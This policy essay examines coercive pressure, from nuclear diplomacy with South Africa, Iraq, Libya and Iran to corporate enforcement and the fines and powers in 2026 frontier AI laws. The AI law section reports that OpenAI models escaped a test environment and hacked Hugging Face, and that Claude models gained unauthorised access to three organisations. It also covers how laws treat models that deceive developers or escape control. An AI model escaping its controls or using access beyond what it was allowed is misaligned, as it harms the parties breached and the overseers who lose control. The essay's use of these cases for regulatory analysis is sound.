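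It is hard to tell how firm Iran's offer was. KIOS (2026), in *U.S.-Iran nuclear talks wrap up with no announcement of a deal*, reported that as a round of talks in Geneva was ending on 26 February, Iranian state television said Iran would not send uranium abroad. The United States still wanted Iran to stop enriching altogether, cut back its missiles and end its support for armed groups. Two days later the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

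According to *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness*, from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (2026), a ceasefire began on 8 April, and on 18 June the two governments signed a memorandum that gave them 60 days to agree on Iran's nuclear programme and the removal of sanctions. They missed the deadline. A Middle Eastern official later said that Iran had come close to a nuclear compromise in talks with Vice President JD Vance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Mediators pressing Iran for nuclear program concessions for US peace talks*.

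In November it was unclear whether the United States wanted a deal with Iran. *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) reported on 9 November that Trump had given his clearest sign yet that diplomacy could prevent more fighting. Three days later Trump said he did not need a deal and told Vance, who had proposed direct talks with Iran, to concentrate on crime and corruption in American cities. According to *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (Arms Control Association, 2026), this suggests that Trump did not plan to focus on an agreement, even though his party had just lost midterm elections that many saw as a vote against the war.

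In early December Iran's navy was keeping the Strait of Hormuz, a vital oil export route, closed to most shipping, and the United States was blockading Iran. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said talks could resume once Iran was confident that the United States was serious. He also wanted conditions that would prevent further attacks. That is a request for assurance, but a government unwilling to make concessions might say the same in public, and nobody outside Iran's leadership has evidence as good as Hussein's tapes to tell which it is.

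Bombing Iran's nuclear sites was a form of denial, and its effect is still uncertain. The sites were heavily damaged, but the uranium may have survived. In November 2026 the IAEA reported regular traffic near the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan, where it thinks Iran keeps much of the uranium, and asked again to inspect them. Iran could respond as Iraq did after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981. Hussein put more resources into the nuclear programme and moved it into secret. By 1990 Iraq was close to enriching uranium on a large scale, and foreign intelligence agencies had missed most of the programme.

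### The cases against the three views

| Episode | Limited demands | Gradual pressure hardens | Compliance must bring safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 1975–88 | Explains the cancelled trial but not the refusal to sign | Fits the growing arsenal | Fits best, since signing promised no relief |
| South Africa, 1989–91 | Fits badly, since the demands had not shrunk | Fits badly, since it gave way after years of pressure | Fits badly, since the change began at home |
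| Iraq, 1991–98 | Explains the destruction of weapons but not the secrecy | Poor test, since sanctions were heavy from the start | Fits best, at least until 1997 |
| Iraq, 2002 | Fits badly, since the United States wanted Hussein gone | Partly fits, since a sudden heavy threat worked | Fits badly |
| Libya, 1986–98 | Fits best, since the United States wanted Qaddafi gone | Partly fits, since Libya kept buying technology | Adds little |
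| Libya, 1999–2003 | Fits well | Fits badly, since long pressure ended in a bargain | Fits well, especially in late 2003 |
| Iran, 2003 | Unclear | Partly fits, since a sudden heavy threat worked | Fits badly |
| Iran, 2015 | Fits well | Fits badly, since rising sanctions ended in a bargain | Fits well |
| Iran, 2018–26 | Fits, since the demands grew | Fits, since Iran enriched further | Fits, since compliance had not kept the sanctions off |

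South Africa in the 1970s and 1980s is the hardest case for the view that emphasises limited demands. The government could have signed the treaty and survived, but it refused because it would have gained little by signing. Libya and Iran in 2015 are the hardest cases for the view that gradual pressure makes its target more resistant, because both reached agreements after years of sanctions. Pauly's theory is weakest at explaining Iraq in 2002 and Iran in 2003, when frightened governments made concessions without much reason to expect safety in return.

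Sanctions alone did not bring down a government in any of the four cases. Foreign armies invaded Iraq, and foreign aircraft helped rebels in Libya. The apartheid government negotiated its own end under pressure from South Africans and from abroad. The Islamic Republic still ruled Iran in December 2026, after decades of sanctions and two wars in less than a year.

Some of the best results for Pauly's theory are in the table, but he chose the cases and knew how most of them had ended. In Libya and Iran, the coercers reduced their demands and improved their promises at about the same time, so the same agreements count in favour of both views. A better test would be a case in which the coercer changed only its demands or only its promises.

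The four cases also influenced one another, so counting them as four separate tests would exaggerate the evidence. South African officials hid their old weapons partly because they had watched inspectors confront Iraq and feared the same treatment. The invasion of Iraq frightened Libya and Iran, and Iran's leaders then watched what happened to Qaddafi.

The four cases also cannot show how often pressure works. All four governments had started nuclear programmes and were on poor terms with the countries threatening them. The cases leave out allies that gave in to pressure, such as South Korea and Taiwan, and any countries that threats kept from starting a programme.

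## How regulators escalate against companies

Regulators pressure companies far more often than governments threaten each other over nuclear weapons. An inspector who finds a blocked fire exit will usually ask the owner to clear it, and will threaten a penalty only if the owner refuses. Ian Ayres, an economist and lawyer, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, developed a theory from this practice in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement*, a later article on how the public reacts to such methods, describes their model of enforcement as arguably the most influential in recent years.

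### The enforcement pyramid

Ayres and Braithwaite arrange a regulator's options from mildest to harshest:

1. Persuasion: an inspector explains the problem and asks the company to fix it.
2. A warning letter.
3. A civil penalty, usually a fine without a criminal charge.
4. Criminal prosecution.
5. Temporary closure of a plant or suspension of the company's licence.
6. Permanent loss of the licence.

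The regulator's possible responses are drawn as a pyramid because most cases are expected to end at the bottom. In this form of graduated pressure, the regulator moves up a step only when the company refuses to cooperate, and becomes friendly again once the company complies.

In Braithwaite's theory of responsive regulation, regulators start with persuasion partly because it uses fewer resources than prosecution. Mine inspectors who prosecute first will spend more time in court than in mines. Braithwaite had also interviewed managers of nursing homes, mines and drug companies, and he believed many of them when they said they obeyed rules out of duty. Treating such managers as crooks makes them resentful, but trusting every manager lets the dishonest ones cheat. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (2)* (2020) quotes Braithwaite as saying the theory is appealing because it makes sense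 of evidence that punishment and persuasion each sometimes work and sometimes backfire.

The theory's boldest claim is that a severe last step makes the mild steps work. A company can ignore a polite request if nothing worse will follow. But a severe sanction is of little use by itself. Broadcasters know that a regulator whose only sanction is taking a station off the air will rarely use it over a minor offence.

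Suppose, with invented numbers, that complying would cost a company 30, closure would cost it 100, and a company that complies goes unpunished. If closure is the only sanction and the company sees a 5 percent chance of it, refusing costs an expected 5, so the company refuses. If the only sanction is instead a fine of 20 that the company considers 80 percent likely, refusing costs an expected 16, which is still less than complying. Now suppose the regulator can close companies that ignore the fine. Having tried the fine first makes closure easier to justify, so the chance of closure rises to 30 percent. Refusing now costs an expected 16 + 30 = 46, so the company complies.

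### Evidence for the pyramid and against it

In 1986 Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky published a study of 96 Australian regulators. One group had enormous powers, such as taking over banks or shutting down broadcasters, but almost never used them and rarely prosecuted anyone. The theory predicts this pattern, but we would also see it if these regulators were timid or too close to the industries they supervised. Ayres and Braithwaite admit that the data could not show how well the agencies achieved their goals.

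*Responsive regulation*, a page on John Braithwaite's website, lists more recent research that he counts as support, including a 2016 review by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues of studies on corporate crime. The review found that offending fell most consistently when authorities combined several measures, and that laws or punishment alone had little effect. This is a good reason to mix persuasion with punishment, but it does not show that regulators should apply them in a particular order or that the last step makes the others work.

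Companies may also comply for reasons other than fear of the harshest sanction. Valerie Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, argues that a tax authority that people regard as legitimate seldom needs to use coercion, although taxpayers know that it could. If so, a regulator that lost its harshest sanction might still secure most of the compliance it had before, as long as people thought it fair.

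The legal scholars Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, object that escalating one step at a time is unwise when a single failure could be catastrophic. A regulator that finds a serious fault in a nuclear reactor, for example, should not begin with persuasion. They also doubt that regulators can easily return to persuasion after punishing a company, and note that competition or a company's own culture may influence it more than anything a regulator does.

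Ayres and Braithwaite concede that persuasion will fail with a profit-seeking company that the regulator will deal with only once. They also discuss a finding by Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin that companies can gain by dragging out negotiations, even when complying would be cheaper than the penalty. They propose making delay itself lead to heavier penalties, which requires a regulator strong enough to keep escalating. Regulators in poor countries often can't do this against large companies, so Braithwaite suggests that they recruit allies, such as campaign groups, as they escalate.

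### Two limits on fines

Fines come in the middle of the pyramid, and many laws rely on them, including new ones on frontier AI. *Crime and punishment* (Becker, 1968) analysed how governments should choose the size of a punishment and how much to spend on catching offenders. In the simplest version of its model, a company cares only about its average profit, so a fine deters an offence only if the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it exceeds the gain.

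Suppose a factory can save $10 million by dumping waste illegally, with a 10 percent chance of getting caught. A $50 million fine would not deter it, because the expected cost is only $5 million. The government would have to raise the fine above $100 million or hire enough inspectors to raise the chance of detection above 20 percent. This is the same rule as *c* < (*p* − *q*)*S*, where *c* is the $10 million the factory gives up by obeying and *q* is zero because obeying brings no fine.

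Regulators may save on inspectors' salaries by raising fines instead, but this works only up to a point, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 just like one of $30,000. Similarly, an electricity company worth $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage, because the company can lose only $100 million.

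Suppose that this company's plant has a 5 percent chance of an accident that would do $2 billion of damage, and that $4.5 million of safety equipment would cut the chance to 1 percent. The equipment would prevent an expected 0.04 × $2 billion = $80 million of damage, far more than it costs. But even if the company must pay for any accident, it can lose at most $100 million. The equipment therefore saves it only 0.04 × $100 million = $4 million, so the company does not buy it. Raising the penalty to $10 billion would not change that decision.

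The company would buy the equipment under a negligence rule, which makes it pay only if it failed to take proper care. Buying it would remove the company's liability and save it 0.05 × $100 million = $5 million. Shavell shows more generally that a negligence rule works on companies too poor for strict liability to deter properly, though it also fails once their assets are small enough. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* notes an exception to his main result, which is that companies in this position can sometimes spend too much on safety, at least when precautions reduce the chance of an accident and not merely its size.

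Fines deter least when an offence is hard to detect and the company can't afford a large fine. Suppose an offence would earn a company $20 million and the chance of detection is 10 percent. Under Becker's rule, the fine must exceed $200 million to deter the offence, but if the company has only $100 million in assets, no fine will deter it. The government has to raise the chance of detection above 20 percent or find another kind of punishment.

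Shavell considers several other remedies, and each has a drawback:

- **Compulsory insurance** makes the company pay for the risk through its premiums. But if the insurer can't tell how careful the company is, the company may take even less care.
- **A minimum level of assets** keeps out companies that could not pay for an accident, but also some that could have paid for the average harm they cause.
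- **Liability for a parent company** helps if the parent has money and can control what the company does.
- **Safety rules** apply before an accident, but the regulator has to know what to require.
- **Prison** can deter managers who do not fear for the company's money, but it is expensive for society.

The last two don't depend on what the company owns. Safety rules are especially useful against very large harms because the regulator can act before the damage occurs.

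### The Clean Air Act and the carmakers

In December 1970 the US Congress ordered carmakers to cut emissions by more than they yet knew how to. By the 1975 model year, new cars had to emit at least 90 percent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (mostly unburnt fuel) than 1970 cars. Nitrogen oxides had to fall by 90 percent by the 1976 model year.

Congress had reason to doubt that the industry would act without pressure. In 1969 the Justice Department had sued the four largest carmakers, accusing them of conspiring to delay pollution controls. They settled by agreeing not to share their research on emissions. According to Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art*, this led to a lack of information, so the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to find out for itself what was possible.

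A carmaker could not legally sell a model without an EPA certificate, and the penalty for doing so was up to $10,000 per car. General Motors sold about 5 million cars a year in the United States, so its fine could have reached $50 billion, more than its annual sales. But Congress allowed the EPA to postpone the 1975 limits by one year if companies had tried in good faith to meet them, the technology was not available, and delay was essential to the public interest.

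Five companies asked for the extra year in the spring of 1972. Time's *Environment* reported Henry Ford II's claim that the timetable would force the "suspension of most U.S. automotive operations". William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, refused the requests that May. He had data on 500 test cars, but the D.C. Circuit's *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973) notes that only one had met the limits and none had run for the required 50,000 miles. Ruckelshaus had adjusted the companies' figures to predict that their cars could comply by 1975.

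The court sent the decision back to him in February 1973. It noted that about 28 percent of American workers outside farming depended for their living on the car industry and its products. It thought wrongly refusing a delay would be riskier than wrongly granting one.

That April Ruckelshaus granted the extra year but set temporary limits in place of the original ones. His decision, printed in the Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), gives these figures in grams per mile:

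| Cars | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
| 1974 national limit | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| 1975 temporary national limit | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| 1975 temporary limit in California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Original 1975 limit | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

The temporary national limits still cut hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions by about 83 percent compared with cars without controls. The California limits were strict enough to require catalytic converters, which turn exhaust gases into less harmful ones. Californians bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, so carmakers could gain experience making converters for that market before fitting them to cars everywhere. Ruckelshaus feared that requiring converters on every car at once would cause parts shortages and faulty assembly, and disrupt the economy.

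The economist Lawrence White observed in *The auto pollution muddle* (1973) that all sides promptly condemned the decision. Time reported that the consumer advocate Ralph Nader called it a capitulation to the industry, while carmakers complained that even the temporary limits were too tough.

During the energy crisis, Congress postponed the full limits further, to 1977. In March 1975 the EPA postponed them to 1978 after finding that converters gave off sulphuric acid mist. A draft White House (1975) message also cited the mist, along with the risk to jobs, as a reason for going slowly. A White House memo from that June shows that President Ford preferred to keep the existing limits for another five years.

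By 1977 the carmakers no longer believed the threat. The president of General Motors said his company would build its 1978 cars to the 1977 standards even if the government closed its plants. In August Congress delayed the stricter standards again.

The original hydrocarbon limit applied to 1980 cars, five years late, and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981 cars, six years late, with exceptions for some models. For nitrogen oxides, Congress had replaced the 1976 target of 0.4 grams per mile with a limit of 1.0 for 1981. The original target took effect only with the 1994 models.

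But the policy eventually worked. Most new cars had catalytic converters by 1975, and Resilience's *How California’s war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules made* (2026) reports that today's cars are 99 percent cleaner than those of 1970. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, concludes that carmakers would probably not have tackled pollution without regulation. Once they started, their engineers became interested in the problem for its own sake and used computers to control how engines burned fuel.

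The government also made its demand easier to meet by addressing a problem the carmakers could not have solved alone, which was that leaded petrol ruins catalytic converters. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* recounts that in 1974 the EPA introduced rules requiring unleaded petrol in cars with catalytic converters.

The delays may have saved the policy by keeping it achievable, or they may have taught the carmakers to hold out for more delays. The temporary limits of 1973 were probably worth the lost year because they required large cuts and forced companies to learn how to make converters. Later delays are harder to defend this way because the companies already had that experience. Late relief is also unfair to a company that has spent heavily on complying, because its slower rivals avoid the expense.

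### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms, with about 85,000 employees, 28,000 of them in the United States. In June 2001 it agreed to pay $7 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, over its audits of the company Waste Management. The payment equaled roughly seven hours of Andersen's revenue, which was about $9.3 billion a year.

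That autumn the SEC began investigating Enron, an energy company whose accounts Andersen had approved. Andersen's staff shredded large numbers of Enron documents. In March 2002 the Justice Department charged the whole firm with obstruction of justice, and in June a jury convicted it. Andersen stopped auditing public companies at the end of August. Most of its staff and clients went elsewhere, many of them to the other four large firms.

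The court fined Andersen $500,000 and put it on probation for five years, but the loss of its clients and its right to audit destroyed the firm. SEC rules barred convicted felons from auditing public companies, and hundreds of clients left before the jury reached a verdict. Andersen might have failed anyway, since it faced huge lawsuits from Enron's investors, and some large clients, including Delta Air Lines, had left before the charge became public.

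In May 2005 the US Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction because the jury instructions had not properly required jurors to find that the firm knew it was doing wrong. By then almost nothing remained of the firm to benefit from the ruling. A court that cancels a fine can order the government to return the money, but it can't restore a company that has lost its staff and clients.

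Andersen also had no safe way to give in. Prosecutors had wanted a guilty plea, but pleading guilty would have made the firm a felon and put its right to audit at risk. The two sides discussed a deal that would have avoided a conviction, but the talks failed in April 2002.

Such deals became much more common afterwards. In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file a charge but promise to drop it after a set period if the company pays a penalty, cooperates and changes how it works. In a non-prosecution agreement, they don't file a charge. The newsletter *Corporate Crime Reporter* counted a combined 11 agreements with large companies from 1992 to 2001, and 23 from 2002 to 2005. By the early 2010s the Justice Department was making roughly 30 to 40 a year.

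Andersen's collapse was one of several causes. The government was also pursuing more corporate fraud after Enron, and in January 2003 new Justice Department guidance allowed prosecutors to offer such deals in return for cooperation. The collapse was clearly still on officials' minds in 2005, when they investigated KPMG, another large accounting firm, for selling illegal tax shelters. A conviction could have left large companies with only three big auditors to choose from. KPMG admitted wrongdoing and paid $456 million, and prosecutors later dropped the charge.

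Andersen's collapse may have made prosecutors too wary of convicting companies. The legal scholar Gabriel Markoff looked for publicly traded companies that failed because of a federal conviction between 2001 and 2010, and found none. This suggests that most companies can survive a conviction, although prosecutors may have offered deals instead to the ones most likely to fail. Andersen was also unusually fragile because its business depended on trust and it needed regulators' permission to audit.

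### When the last step would destroy the target

Congress wanted the carmakers to change their future products, so they could end the pressure by complying. Prosecutors were punishing Andersen for past conduct that it could not undo. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether delay generally works better than prosecution.

In both cases, though, the last step would greatly harm people who had done nothing wrong. The government never stopped the carmakers from selling cars, and by 1977 General Motors could openly defy it. Prosecutors did take the last step against Andersen, and were more reluctant to take it afterwards. Ayres and Braithwaite expect a severe last step to make the milder ones more effective, but it can do so only if companies think the regulator might use it. Companies find that less believable the more a country depends on them.

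Deferred prosecution agreements solve part of this problem. They give a company a demand that it can meet and survive, along with a written promise of relief. But the charge has to remain a real threat. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion over claims that it had deceived regulators about the 737 MAX, after two crashes killed 346 people. In 2024 the Justice Department said Boeing had broken the agreement, but it never took the company to trial. The two sides made another deal, and in November 2025 a judge dismissed the charge at the department's request. Other companies could reasonably conclude that if they break an agreement, they will get a new one.

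Regulators can also punish a company without imposing the consequence that would put it out of business. In 2014 the bank Credit Suisse pleaded guilty to helping Americans evade taxes and paid $2.6 billion, but American regulators let it keep operating. It collapsed nine years later for other reasons.

As a last step, banking law lets regulators take a bank from its owners with much less harm to everyone else. When Washington Mutual was failing in September 2008, regulators seized it and sold its operations to JPMorgan Chase. Its branches opened the next day and depositors lost nothing, though shareholders lost nearly everything. The case shows only that such a takeover is possible, because regulators were dealing with a failing bank rather than punishing a defiant one. But a regulator that could take a company from its owners without closing it would have less reason to hesitate, and the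 owners would have more reason to believe the threat.

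## What the law now demands of frontier AI developers and what it costs them

The laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to provide information. A developer has to describe its models, publish a safety plan and report serious accidents. Some duties involve testing, but very few require restraint by stopping a company from building or releasing anything. The laws also do not let a regulator take over a developer as it could take over a failing bank.

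### Which developers the laws cover

Legislators usually decide which models to cover by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, because bigger training runs have tended to produce more capable models. The EU's AI Act covers every general-purpose model on the European market, wherever its developer is based. It adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and applies most of its duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to follow California's law closely.

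| Law | Models and companies covered | Dates | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, strictest tier | Models above 10²⁵ operations | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 3% of the previous year's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
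| New York RAISE Act | As in California | In force from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Illinois legislators passed a similar bill, SB 315. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, published while the bill awaited the governor's signature, finds the same core requirements in all three states' texts: safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections.

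### What developers have to report

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and how it would respond to that risk. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control.

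The developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. It has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York allows 72 hours.

California's SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The attack is not known to have hurt anyone or to have caused anything like $1 billion of damage, so it would count as an incident only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law also excludes deception during a test designed to provoke deception.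 Lawyers could argue either way about whether the escape qualifies, so a developer might not have to report the kind of escape the law was meant to reveal.

The EU requires more documents. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical records, give information about their models to the companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also report serious incidents.

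Reporting can lead to restraint indirectly. A company that had to publish evidence that its model could help someone make a biological weapon would probably hesitate to release the model, partly because injured people could use that evidence in court. But the duty to report covers only what the company has found, so a company that expects bad findings to hurt it has a reason not to look very hard.

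### Testing and audits

The EU goes furthest on testing. Its AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to reduce the risks they find. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, as saying developers of very capable models must use outside experts. However, the Act allows internal testing. Outside evaluators are expected under the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can sign to show they comply with the Act, but the Code allows exceptions.

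SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use outside evaluators but does not require them to use any. A California Assembly committee analysis called the bill "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes a stricter bill backed by some New York legislators, known as RAISE Act 2.0, which would require yearly outside audits, quarterly reports on research that AI systems carry out, and a senior officer's signature on the company's filings.

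### Limits on building and releasing models

Legislators in both California and New York passed a stronger rule that never became law. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 contained a similar ban, but the amendments Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated removed it.

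California still requires a large developer to follow its own framework and can fine it for failing to do so, which makes a promise not to release a model above some level of risk enforceable. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore loosen its limit and then release a model that the old limit would have ruled out.

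Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice promise to go on developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. They set the criteria themselves, but the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, can challenge their reasoning. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or withdraw it from the market, which makes it the only one of these regulators with a general power to impose restraint.

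The law firmly bans some narrow uses of AI. On 2 December 2026 the EU began to prohibit AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. Developers can meet this demand by training their models to refuse such requests. Outsiders can test whether the models do refuse, and few companies depend on the sales they would lose. Those that do, such as the makers of "nudification" apps, may well go out of business, as the EU intends.

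The United States has also limited access to frontier models, without an AI law. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’* reports that two members of Congress said the Commerce Department had used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking capabilities. A government can evidently use existing trade powers to impose restraint.

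### How the EU can escalate

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. They resemble the enforcement pyramid, although the Act does not require the Commission to climb it in order:

1. Ask a developer for documents and information.
2. Evaluate the model, with access to it if necessary.
3. Tell the developer to comply or to reduce a serious risk.
4. Fine the developer.
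5. Restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it.

Refusing an information request can by itself bring a fine (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Act also lets a developer de-escalate by proposing ways to reduce a risk. The Commission can then make that proposal binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates the requests to 1 September and counts more than 30 recipients. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable, because he is a lawyer whose firm represents developers in dealings with the EU.

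By then, the AI Office had more specific reasons to ask questions. After OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face, Anthropic admitted that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* attributes the breaches to a testing partner's mistake, which gave the models real internet access when they should have been in a simulation.

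Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's summary of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said in Dublin the same day that the office was asking about security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

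Reports differ on when the AI Office asked in detail about the incidents. Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, says it was in October. But Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that her officials had sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic the previous Friday, 6 November. The reports may describe different letters, since KultureGeek says each company received two requests and the replies arrived on 24 November.

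The later questions were about how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and whether any had affected Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) were doing. Heavier fines for not reporting would not solve that problem, because companies can't report escapes they haven't noticed.

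In December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It had not fined either company.

A formal case would face a legal obstacle because the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market, and the escapes happened during tests. Some lawyers think this puts the escapes beyond the Commission's reach. But Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale, and Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to assess risk. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce a fine, so a developer with a good argument about the exemption has more reason to hold out.

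Proceedings may also be slow. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules under which any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. A company could then gain less by stalling. But developers replace their leading models within months, so a fine that arrives years later may concern a model that nobody uses any more.

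### Fines against fast-growing revenue

OpenAI reportedly took in about $13 billion in 2025. The EU could have fined it at most 3 percent of that in 2026, or about $390 million. In late September 2026, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $70 billion a year. If that is right, the maximum fine was less than 0.6 percent of current annual revenue, or about two days' sales.

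When a company is growing, a fine based on past turnover takes a smaller share of its current revenue. If revenue is now *g* times last year's, a fine of 3 percent of last year's turnover equals 3/*g* percent of current revenue. That is 3 percent for a company with flat sales, 1.5 percent for one that has doubled its sales, and 0.6 percent for one that has grown fivefold.

The comparison makes the fine look a little too light, because a run rate annualizes revenue from a recent month or quarter, which may not last. On the usual reading of such rules, the maximum fine depends on revenue in the year before the decision, so a fine in 2027 would be based on 2026 revenue. A slow investigation therefore raises the maximum fine for a company that is still growing.

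Even so, the fine is small compared with the cost of restraint. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator wants OpenAI to hold back a model for three months and that the delay would cost the company $1 billion. If refusing were certain to bring a $390 million fine, OpenAI would still be $610 million better off refusing.

If Europe supplied 15 percent of $70 billion in revenue (again an invented share), a one-year ban from the European market would remove $10.5 billion in sales. Even a 10 percent chance of such a ban would mean an expected loss of $1.05 billion in sales, slightly more than the $1 billion cost of the delay, at least before subtracting whatever the company saved by serving fewer customers.

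A ban would be much easier to reverse than the conviction that destroyed Arthur Andersen, but it would hurt European businesses that rely on the model. Bloomberg notes that even formal investigations could worsen relations with the United States, because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. Like the carmakers in the 1970s, a developer may doubt that the regulator would accept such damage to its own interests.

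American fines are even lower, but several bills would raise them. Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act in the Senate in September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. Mills reports that it would allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, though that figure comes from a trade-news site, not the bill's text. The federal draft that the Future of Privacy Forum compares with state laws would allow up to $1 million a day. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous model and fine the company up to $20 million a day for disobeying.

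The table compares these penalties with revenue of $65 billion a year. Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed that level by the end of July 2026, according to a Reuters report citing one source.

| Law or bill | Status | Most a company could owe for one violation lasting a year | Share of $65 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | $1 million | 0.002% |
| RAISE Act, later violation | In force from January 2027 | $3 million | 0.005% |
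| Warner, Schatz and Kim's bill | Proposed | $91 million | 0.14% |
| Federal discussion draft | Proposed | $365 million | 0.56% |
| RAISE Act 2.0, later violation | Proposed | $1.1 billion | 1.7% |
| AI Kill Switch Act, defying an order | Proposed | $7.3 billion | 11% |

A company with $65 billion in yearly revenue earns $1 million in about eight minutes. Several violations would multiply the penalties, but ten simultaneous violations of Warner, Schatz and Kim's bill would still cost only about 1.4 percent of revenue. Even the largest penalty in the table might not make the company withdraw a very successful product. The company takes in about $178 million a day, and if one model brought in more than $20 million of profit a day, paying the fine would cost less than switching the model off. A court could also order the company to comply.

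Some bills set a minimum fine instead of a maximum, so the penalty could grow with the company. A separate Warner bill would fine developers at least $100,000 a day for denying the National Security Agency access to a model for testing. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* notes that the government would first have to give the developer notice and seven days to comply. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a proposal by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal to make government testing a condition of release, with a minimum fine of $1 million a day.

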